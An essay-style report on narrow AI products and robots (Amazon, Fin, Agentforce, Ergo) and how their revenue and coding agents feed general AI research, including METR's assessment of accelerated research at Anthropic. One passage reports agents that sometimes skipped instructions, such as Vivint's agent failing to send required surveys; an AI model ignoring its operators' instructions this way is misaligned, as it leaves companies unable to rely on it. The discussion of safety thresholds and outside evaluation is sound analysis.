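Amazon has a million narrow robots and still wants broader ones. The narrow robots may even have increased that interest, because once machines carry the shelves, handling the products accounts for more of the remaining labor. But Amazon is mainly buying robots that can handle more kinds of objects, and it still uses different machines for different tasks. Its workers put items on shelves billions of times a year, so it has enough of each kind of work to keep specialized machines busy.

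### Humanoids

Companies that build humanoid robots are betting that one body can do many jobs. In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, and use the space to build its humanoid, Optimus. Both cars were old models that sold in small numbers, so Tesla gave up little existing profit. It is now setting up a production line designed to eventually make up to a million robots a year, more than the number of industrial robots the world's factories installed in 2025.

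So far this is only a plan, and Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. He also said Optimus could reach homes in about a year and might eventually bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue. He warned that scaling up production would be far harder than designing the robot, because almost every part is new. His earlier predictions about driverless cars were too optimistic, which is a good reason to expect delays.

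Some humanoids already do paid work on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began paying Agility Robotics to use Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic containers in a warehouse in Georgia. Agility reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers by November 2025, an average of about 200 a day over that period. Digit has a general-purpose body, but GXO uses it for a narrow job. The payments show that a customer sees some value in the robot, but not that it can switch easily between jobs.

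Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, told AFP in November 2025 that building humanoids was a bit like "doing technology for technology's sake", SpaceDaily reports. He thinks engineers should start with the problem and let it determine the shape of the machine. Amazon's shelving robot is a good example, since it has a conveyor belt in each finger instead of copying the human hand.

The best argument for humanoids is that people design buildings, tools and vehicles for human bodies. A company could mass-produce one kind of robot and sell it for thousands of jobs that are each too small to justify a specialized machine. Brady's reasoning suits a company of Amazon's size, but a small workshop can't pay engineers to design a machine for every problem.

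### Can robots learn dexterity?

General-purpose robots need skilled hands as well as capable models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids won't learn dexterity from watching people, because people rely heavily on touch and video doesn't record it. Until recently, most robots in commercial use had little sense of touch. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon, calls the typical robot "numb and dumb" because when it hits something unexpectedly, it either stops or smashes through.

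Amazon's shelving robot provides some evidence for this view. Hudson and colleagues found that its cameras alone underestimated the available space by 36 millimeters on average. When the robot also pushed against the stored items and measured the force, the average error almost disappeared, although individual estimates still varied by about as much as before. But force measurements weren't always enough. One soft toy bent as the robot pushed it toward the shelf, slid along the edge and fell to the floor. The robot didn't detect this because soft objects don't transmit force consistently.

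There are two good replies to the skeptics. First, a robot doesn't need humanlike hands if engineers can simplify the task, as Amazon did with the metal plank. But this works best for a single task, so it supports specialized robots more than general ones. Second, working robots can collect the touch data that videos lack. If Brooks is right about video, companies with thousands of robots in paid work may have an important advantage over laboratories with only a few.

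Even if robots take decades to become dexterous, that needn't delay AGI, which requires only cognitive work. A company could build a system that designs a better gripper long before any robot can pack a suitcase. The skeptics' doubts about dexterity matter more for predicting how soon AI could do physical work without people.

Narrow robots also tend to produce data with little variety. Amazon's shelving robot usually put the largest item that would fit into the smallest suitable space, so Hudson and colleagues had many examples of tight fits and few of anything else. To learn more, they had the robot try less promising moves up to 5% of the time. A company that cares only about this month's output has little reason to do this, because getting data that would help a more general robot means accepting some extra failures in a business that already works.

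## Enterprise AI agents: limited products built on general models

An AI agent that answers a company's customers has a job about as narrow as a warehouse robot's. The robot can't do much else without new equipment, but the language model inside the agent can usually also write code, translate, and summarize contracts. The agent's job is narrow because the company using it rules most of this out. If the agent's seller rents that model, each sale also brings in money for a developer of general AI.

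### How a company limits an agent

Fin is a customer-service agent from a company that was called Intercom until 2026. Suppose an online shop's customer asks Fin about a refund on a subscription. Fin first searches material the shop has provided, such as help pages. If the customer only wants to know the refund policy, the conversation may end there.

Paying the refund requires an action in the shop's billing system. Intercom suggests that the shop write a procedure for actions like this, which have to follow business rules reliably. A procedure combines tools, written guidance and steps that can branch. For example, the shop might let Fin refund any payment less than 30 days old and send requests to refund older ones to an employee. Fin checks the date through a data connector, which retrieves information from the shop's systems, so it can look up only what the shop has connected. The permitted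 actions can also differ between customers, and Intercom lets outside software request the list for each user.

Fin hands some conversations to a person by default. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, the shop can add fixed handover rules based on data, such as order size, and instructions in ordinary language. The help pages collected in Intercom's *Train* also cover asking an employee for help with a reply and what Fin should do when no employee is available. At a handover, Fin should leave a note with the customer's request, the data it collected, the results of any checks, its reason for stopping and a recommended next step. Intercom tells customers to write this format into the procedure rather than rely on "Fin's general reasoning" to choose what to include.

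These limits work much like a robotaxi's operational design domain. Fin acts alone inside them and hands over to a person outside them. Companies need such limits partly because they can't describe everything they want in advance. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to contracts between people, which never cover every situation. But an agent's domain is much easier to widen than a robot's. To let Fin change delivery addresses, the shop writes another procedure and connects another database, without changing the model.

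### Use, revenue and cases resolved

Fin was resolving almost 2 million customer issues a week in March 2026 and had nearly $100 million in recurring revenue, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. That revenue works out to about $1 per issue, close to the 99 cents the company has charged for each resolution. However, VentureBeat gives 2 million as the number of conversations Fin handles a week, which would mean fewer resolutions and about $1.30 for each.

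In the company's own tests, Fin resolved 73.1% of issues without human help. Salesforce, a much larger seller of business software, agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce (2026) mentions examples in which agents resolved 76% of support volume on average. A buyer announcing a deal will naturally choose good examples, so 73% is probably the better guide. Even that may be too high, since a customer who gives up can be hard to tell apart from one who is satisfied.

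Fin's per-resolution pricing creates an incentive to automate more. If Fin resolves 2 million issues a week at a rate of 73%, raising the rate by one percentage point would add about 27,000 resolutions a week, worth $1.4 million a year.

Salesforce already had its own product, Agentforce, whose annual recurring revenue was $1.2 billion early in fiscal 2027, about three times that of a year before. In the third quarter, Salesforce's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). A task can be much smaller than a resolved case, so this number can't be compared with Fin's.

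### Does the money reach the makers of general models?

For most of Fin's history, Intercom paid outside developers for the models that wrote its answers, first OpenAI for versions of GPT and later Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.0. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarizing task.

The payments can also stop. Intercom moved the summarizing task to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had extra training for the task. In March 2026 Intercom replaced Claude as well, and almost all of Fin's English chats and emails now run on Intercom's own model, Apex. Intercom built Apex by training an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own customer-service data. It hasn't disclosed which open-weight model it used, according to The Letter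 Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026).

So Fin still depends on general AI, but the developer of the model that Apex is built on may receive no money from Apex. Sales of narrow products pay for general research mainly when the seller rents its model from the model's developer. Fin remains a "very heavy" customer of Anthropic, both for other parts of its product and for Claude Code, a coding agent that its engineers use.

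Customer service also contributes little funding by itself. If Salesforce passed on a fifth of Agentforce's $1.2 billion to model developers, they would receive $240 million a year. Alphabet spent that much on capital investment in less than half a day in the third quarter of 2026. The funding effect of narrow products depends on the combined payments from thousands of them.

Companies that give models away need some other income. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, in December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) points out that Amazon could benefit when customers pay it to host the model. In that case, a narrow product still helps pay for a general model through computing fees.

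### How a supplier and a specialist share the money

In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) model a supplier that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it to one field. The two first agree on how to split the revenue. The supplier then decides how good to make the general model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. In their example, the supplier brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue equals performance, so an 80/20 split gives the supplier 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

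Each side chooses its investment by comparing its share of the extra revenue with its own cost. Let δ be the supplier's share, and let each side's cost rise with the square of the performance it adds, multiplied by c₀ for the supplier and c₁ for the specialist. Their best choices are then:

Supplier's contribution = δ / 2c₀

Specialist's contribution = (1 − δ) / 2c₁

Suppose revenue is in millions of dollars, c₀ is 0.02, and c₁ is 0.01, so the specialist can improve the product more cheaply.

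| | Supplier keeps all revenue | Supplier keeps two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contribution to performance | 25 | 16.7 |
| Specialist's contribution | 0 | 16.7 |
| Total revenue | $25 million | $33.3 million |
| Supplier's spending | $12.5 million | $5.6 million |
| Supplier's profit | $12.5 million | $16.7 million |
| Specialist's profit | $0 | $8.3 million |

The supplier earns more by giving up a third of the revenue, because the specialist then has a reason to work. Keeping two-thirds maximizes the supplier's profit at these costs. But the supplier spends less than half as much on the general model, so when there is only one specialist, a successful partnership can reduce general research.

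This changes once the supplier has many specialists, because improving the general model then raises revenue in every field at once. If ten specialists accepted the same terms, the supplier would bring performance to 167 instead of 16.7 and spend $556 million instead of $5.6 million. The assumed costs affect the size of these increases but not their direction. Laufer and colleagues also find that some specialists will contribute nothing and sell the general model as it is, while others will stay out. Those who sell it unchanged still help pay for it if they share their revenue.

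The basic game assumes that both sides earn nothing if they fail to agree, but Fin could have used open-weight models instead. If the specialist in the example could earn $10 million with a free model, it would refuse to give up two-thirds of the revenue, and the supplier could keep at most 60%. Good free models reduce what specialists pay for rented ones, even if the specialists don't switch.

### BloombergGPT

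Bloomberg paid the whole cost of building BloombergGPT, a specialized financial model that GPT-4 soon outperformed. Shijie Wu and colleagues at the company described the model in March 2023. They trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Training took about 1.3 million graphics-processor hours, which would cost $2.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

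OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues, a group from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* These are approximate scores out of 100:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions that need calculations from financial reports | 43 | 76 |
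| Judging whether financial posts and headlines are positive or negative | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names of people, companies and places in contracts | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 had its biggest lead in the task that needed the most reasoning and lost only at finding names, though some of these public tests may have been in its training data. OpenAI had surely spent far more on training, so the result is better evidence about scale than about breadth. But the two are connected commercially, because OpenAI could spread its costs over customers in every industry and Bloomberg couldn't.

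On the gold headlines, a version of the older language model BERT trained for that one task scored about 95, though BERT is less than a hundredth of BloombergGPT's size. BloombergGPT scored lower than a larger general model on most tasks and lower than a much smaller specialized model on at least one. Unlike Bloomberg, Intercom started from a general model that someone else had already trained, so it paid only to adapt it.

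### When a smaller or specialized model wins

Apex resolved 73.1% of issues in Fin's tests, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fin says Apex is also faster and cheaper and makes fewer things up. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, which cut its unresolved conversations by about a fifth. Fin credits billions of past interactions, which let it train and test the model on real customer-service work. It argues that general models are "over-serving" this market because they are more intelligent than the job requires.

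Raising the share of cases an agent resolves by two percentage points can be worth paying for. If a person costs $5 for each case the agent can't resolve, the improvement saves the customer an average of 10 cents per case across all cases.

The investor Tomasz Tunguz doubts that such leads will last. In *Would you choose one software over another*, he writes that specialized models have tended to lose their advantage as general ones improve, though he thinks a shortage of computing power could favor efficient models. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since Fin's comparison, but Fin has improved too. According to Fin, its Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first version. A specialist also doesn't have to get its lead from a single training run, because it can start again from a newer open-weight model, which Bloomberg couldn't do cheaply in 2023.

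Fin's phone agent also has a specialized model, Apex Flash. Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* reports a 24.5% increase in resolution rates and replies that come 0.43 seconds sooner than with Fin's previous phone agent. The faster replies matter because callers notice pauses. This comparison is weaker evidence for specialization because other parts of the product may have improved too.

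Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia make the general case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They observe that most of an agent's calls to its model are for repetitive, limited tasks, such as turning a request into a database query or filling in a form. A model small enough to run on a consumer device can often do these tasks, and they say running one with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one 10 to 25 times as large. After examining three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could reliably handle about 40% to 70% of the agents' calls.

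Those percentages are the researchers' judgments, not results from agents that made the switch. The remaining calls may also be the ones that decide whether a task succeeds. Belcak and colleagues accept that agents will need large models for some work, and the method they recommend starts with an agent running on a large model. A company records the agent's calls, groups similar ones and trains a small model on each group. The large model's developer is paid for the calls at first, then loses the easiest ones to the small models.

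### Ergo and the price of a failure

A model that costs little to run can still be expensive if people have to fix its work. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo passed 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, which implies that Opus cost about $14.10 per task.

If someone repairs every failure, the average cost of a finished task is:

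Price of an attempt + share of attempts that fail × cost of a repair

Ergo passes about 65% of tasks and Opus about 85%, so Ergo needs 20 more repairs in every 100 tasks, but each Ergo attempt costs 90% less. The total costs are equal when a repair costs 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as much as an Opus attempt. That is about $64, or 38 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If repairs cost more than that, Opus is cheaper overall.

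A company can also try Ergo first and give Opus only the tasks that Ergo fails. The last column below assumes that automatic tests catch every failure at no cost, and that Ergo can't solve any task that Opus can't.

| Cost of a repair | Ergo alone | Opus alone | Ergo first, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $8.33 | $17.04 | $9.23 |
| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 | $15.70 |
| $200 | $70.61 | $43.50 | $35.69 |

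Using both is the cheapest option once a repair costs more than about $25. But if only an engineer can tell whether the code works, an engineer has to review Ergo's attempts before passing the failures on, which may remove much of the advantage. For this reason, The Rundown AI advises companies to count retries and human review.

The break-even point also depends on the tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%, so Ergo, the cheaper model, would have the lower total cost however much a repair cost. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo passed only 20.5% and Opus 60.1%. At the same price ratio, Opus would be cheaper on those tasks once a repair cost 2.3 times as much as its attempt.

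Adam Bien, a software developer, gave both models the same job, preparing a web page from a podcast transcript. His *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents* puts the cost at $0.21 to $0.35 with Ergo and $1.04 with Opus, a much smaller difference than Amazon reported. Both finished the job, but Opus found 32 verified links to Ergo's 20 and prompted him for approval before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien considered this worth the higher price.

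The example measures returns to capability, or what a buyer gains from a model that succeeds more often at the same work. It doesn't measure returns to generality, since a company that only writes software would face the same choice. Still, demand for fewer failures gives developers a reason to build stronger models, and so far the strongest have mostly been general.

### Companies that widened or cut back their agents

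Fin has expanded its business while staying in customer service. It went from written messages to phone calls, and in April 2026 it began selling direct access to its models so that other developers could build their own agents on them. Intercom announced the change in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*, a title that suggests the company wanted to disrupt its own business. Fin had earlier argued in *The age of vertical models is here* that companies using the same general model as everyone else have no lasting advantage.

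Salesforce is expanding its share of the market through acquisitions. It wanted Fin partly to serve smaller companies that need an agent quickly, and it has since completed that purchase and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, another customer-service company, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. It has also connected its customer records to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, so a salesperson can update records by talking to a general assistant, while the company's existing permissions still apply. People then see the general model as the product, while Salesforce supplies the data and the limits.

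The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules in Agentforce because language models sometimes skipped instructions. Vivint, a home-security company, had told its agent to send a survey after every conversation, but it sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce added automatic triggers to make sure the surveys went out.

Other companies gave work back to people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice agent, then reversed the decision and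 apologized, admitting it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the staff.

In 2024, McDonald's ended a test of automated ordering, developed with IBM, at more than 100 drive-throughs. It said it wanted to explore other suppliers and still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

Vivint and Klarna cut back because of problems with reliability or quality, and the bank did so because it had misjudged how much work remained for people. None of them cut back because a limited agent was already profitable enough. All three buy AI, so their decisions affect general research mainly through what they pay for models.

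## Coding agents: a paying field that speeds up AI research

Coding is a narrow field that pays well, and coding agents, which write, run and repair software, can also do part of the work of general AI research, because AI researchers spend much of their time programming. A customer-service agent can help that research only by bringing in money. Developing coding agents speeds up a laboratory's progress toward general systems if the income and tools are worth more to that effort than the researchers and computers diverted from it, and slows it if they are worth less.

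### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic is a good test because it sells mostly to businesses and has had to publish its accounts. On October 26, 2026, it filed an S-1, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's summary of the filing, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). An amended version added results for the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter totals.

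| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third and went back to a loss. If profits from a limited field make companies comfortable, its spending should have begun to slow after the second quarter. Without the $5 billion expense, it would have made about $4.4 billion in the third quarter, although it would also have had fewer computers to serve its customers. It has promised to spend another $895.4 billion on computing in future years, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That is more than it could use if it meant to live off its present products.

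Coding's share of the revenue is harder to determine. The investment-research company PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. The $2.5 billion dates from early 2026, when Anthropic's total revenue was about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly an eighth of the total. Coding as a whole brings in more, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their programming tools.

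About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. The company therefore earns more when an agent works on a program for three hours than when it stops after three minutes to ask for help, which gives Anthropic a direct reason to make its agents more autonomous.

Research spending is just as hard to isolate, because Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs include the computers that answer customers as well as those that researchers use. These costs were about $7.3 billion in 2025, or 160% of revenue, and about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of revenue. In 2025 sales didn't cover them, so investors paid the rest in the hope of later profits. By 2026 customers were paying for all of the computing, with more than half of revenue left for other costs.

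Growth on this scale may not last. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. He points out that more revenue also means more money for computing. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but it rose 47% in the third quarter, a pace of less than fivefold a year.

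### What a laboratory gives up

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating videos, to concentrate on coding and business customers. The app had been out for less than six months. Generating video takes a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI could use for products that earned more.

Whether this hurt general research depends on how useful video models are for it. OpenAI had presented Sora in 2024 as a step toward simulating the physical world, and such a simulator might help train robots or general agents. But the Sora app was also a narrow product, and much of its computing power went to clips that people made for fun, so OpenAI mostly replaced one product with another. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped training larger general models in order to sell more coding tools, which would be a clearer case of diversion.

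Anthropic's own plans suggest the opposite. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core of the business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor pitch is a fair source on how a company intends to use the money it raises, though it is biased about how well the plan will work.

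### From computing power to output and back

The research group Epoch AI has modeled a similar feedback loop for a whole economy. Its 2025 model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), has three parts that affect one another.

The first part turns investment into "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Investment can buy chips and data centers or fund research that improves chips and algorithms. The second part turns effective compute into automation. Training a larger model lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, while running more copies gives each automated task more "digital workers". The same computers can't do both at once, so the model splits them between the two uses. In the third part, people, digital workers and ordinary capital together produce the economy's output. People consume some of this output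 and invest the rest, partly in more effective compute, which allows further automation.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an economy produces $100 trillion a year and spends $1 trillion on AI. The spending doubles effective compute, which automates another 2% of tasks and raises output by $3 trillion. If people invest a tenth of that gain in AI, the next round has a budget of $1.3 trillion. But the next doubling takes twice as much effective compute as the last one. If research has meanwhile halved the price of effective compute, the doubling costs only $1 trillion, which the budget covers. If the price has fallen by only a tenth, it costs $1.8 trillion and progress slows. So the cycle speeds up only when better technology and growing budgets together increase effective compute faster than the amount needed for each doubling rises.

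GATE slows the circuit further by charging extra for building data centers and factories quickly, and by setting limits on how efficient hardware can become. It also makes several simplifying assumptions that affect what it can say about narrow products:

- Effective compute drives AI progress, and a shortage of suitable data never gets in the way.
- The list of tasks is fixed, and a simple rule links effective compute to the share of them that AI can do.
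- Displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave work for good, depending on which version the user picks.
- A single benevolent planner makes every investment, with the aim of giving people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

The planner assumption matters most here. A planner has no old product to protect, so the replacement effect can't arise, and it has no rivals to keep out. GATE also assumes that more compute lets AI do more kinds of work, which someone who expects coding ability to stay in coding would deny. It is therefore best read as describing how early automation can pay for later automation across a whole economy if nothing stops AI from becoming more general.

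In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring. An optional addition instead gives investors initial beliefs about how much compute automation needs, which they revise as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and make automation more gradual.

Suppose a $100 billion data center will return $150 billion if AI keeps improving with scale and $30 billion if it doesn't. An investor who is sure AI will keep improving builds it, but one who thinks the chances are even expects only $90 billion back and doesn't. For the second investor, a $10 billion trial that settles the question is worth paying for even if the trial itself earns nothing. It has an even chance of leading to a $50 billion gain, which is worth $25 billion on average. Investment therefore starts small and jumps if the trial shows that AI keeps improving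 with scale.

Coding agents have earned money and given investors evidence about whether larger models would be profitable. After each quarter of growing sales, investors were willing to supply far more money than the sales brought in. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash when it filed its S-1, several times its total revenue to that point.

### Moving researchers to products

Suppose that the speed of a laboratory's research depends on the square root of research computing times researchers:

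Speed = √(C × R)

C is the computing power available for experiments and R is the number of researchers, each with a starting value of 1. If the laboratory moves 20% of its researchers to products, R falls to 0.8 and research slows by about 11%. A 25% rise in computing power makes up for this, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If computing power doubles instead, research is about 26% faster than before, even with 20% fewer researchers.

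Coding tools add a third factor by letting each researcher do more. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, Gwern's formula for work that people share with AI gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 times.

| | Computing | Researchers | Effect of tools | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A fifth of researchers move to products | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |
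| The same, with 25% more computing | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, with twice the computing | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.26 |
| The same, with better tools but no more computing | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.20 |
| The same, with better tools and twice the computing | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.70 |

The tools alone more than make up for the lost researchers. This separates coding from customer service, which can raise only the first factor.

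The extra computing can cost little compared with a successful product's revenue. If a laboratory rents $4 billion of research computing a year, another 25% costs $1 billion, which Anthropic took in every five or six days in the third quarter of 2026. But C includes only the computers that researchers can use. If a laboratory doubles its computers but customer demand cuts the share for research from 50% to 31%, research computing rises by only about 25%, just enough to bring the laboratory back to where it started.

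The square root also treats people and computers as equally important and fairly easy to substitute for each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses slightly different exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing. The laboratory would then need 31% more computing to replace a fifth of its researchers, and doubling its computing would make research 21% faster even without them. If every experiment needed a person's full attention, more computers could not replace anyone, and research would slow by the full 20%.

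### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried to measure how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied employee surveys, staffing data, and the computing used for training and test results for released and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

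The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. From the index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers.

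Lorica reports that other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. If that is the better measure, speed rose by less than half the headline increase.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The estimated speed-up was well above what some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who has modeled how AI affects AI research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

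Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. That is plausible, since a list of methods that doubled the pace of research would be very useful to a competitor, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do more of it.

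### How much faster are the researchers?

AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half. To double the total while training runs keep growing at the same rate, better methods must supply three times as much, 1.5 instead of 0.5. Finding better methods takes labor and computers for experiments. If the square-root rule holds and the computers stay the same, tripling the output takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times. She then raises it to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally put their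 speed-up at about 12 times.

Tadepalli objects to the assumption that the amount of computing stays the same. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas would buy more computing to test them. If research computing grew as much as labor did, tripling the output would need only three times as much of each. He concludes that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computing doesn't rule this out, because the computing used for small experiments is separate from the computing used to train the final model.

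If METR is right, coding helps research mainly through the tools. If Tadepalli is right, much of the benefit comes from the additional computing that Anthropic buys with sales revenue and with money from investors impressed by those sales. The coding business has not held back Anthropic's general research in either case.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". By Cotra's account, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power.

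In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

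Anthropic then quickly changed its position, warning in an amended S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and announcing in a second amendment, on November 10, that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold on its own, though it called this uncertain.

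Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it some incentive to announce that its research was speeding up. But the announcement also invited stricter safety demands, and METR, an outside evaluator, had reached a similar conclusion five days earlier. Both agree that research is speeding up, which matters more than the exact date Anthropic's speedup passed a factor of two.

### Does skill in coding carry over?

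A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it leads to AGI. Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can run the program and check the result. Developers can give a model millions of practice problems and grade its answers automatically, which they can't do for legal strategies or mergers. Faster progress in coding might therefore produce models that are superb at programming but mediocre at most other work.

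METR's evidence doesn't settle this because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the results apply to messier work. Ergo's weak results on Amazon's very long tasks suggest that skill may not carry over even within coding.

The first reply is that coding agents run on general models, and some of what helps with long programming projects, such as keeping a plan in view and noticing mistakes, should help elsewhere. This expectation is reasonable but may be wrong, because a laboratory could raise its coding scores with training that does nothing for work on contracts.

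A better reply is that a coding agent needn't be good at law to help produce a system that is. It only has to help researchers find better ways to train models, much like the automated research services that Drexler described. Its programming skill then has to carry over only to AI research, which is much closer to programming than law is.

Besides writing code, an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. That judgment is hard to test automatically because getting the answer may take weeks and a lot of computing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

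The objection is most convincing where AI has to learn from experience inside real organizations, as Narayanan expects, because faster research doesn't make a law firm's cases arrive any sooner. But faster research could reduce the number of cases a model needs, as practice in simulation did in Cotra's illustration. Coding agents help with research problems like finding training methods that do this.

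Money from coding is easier to use in other fields than coding skill is. A laboratory can spend it on robots, biology or collecting examples of legal work. Even if programming turned out to be a technical dead end, it would still have paid for research in other directions, as long as the laboratory chose to continue that research.

### Forecasts

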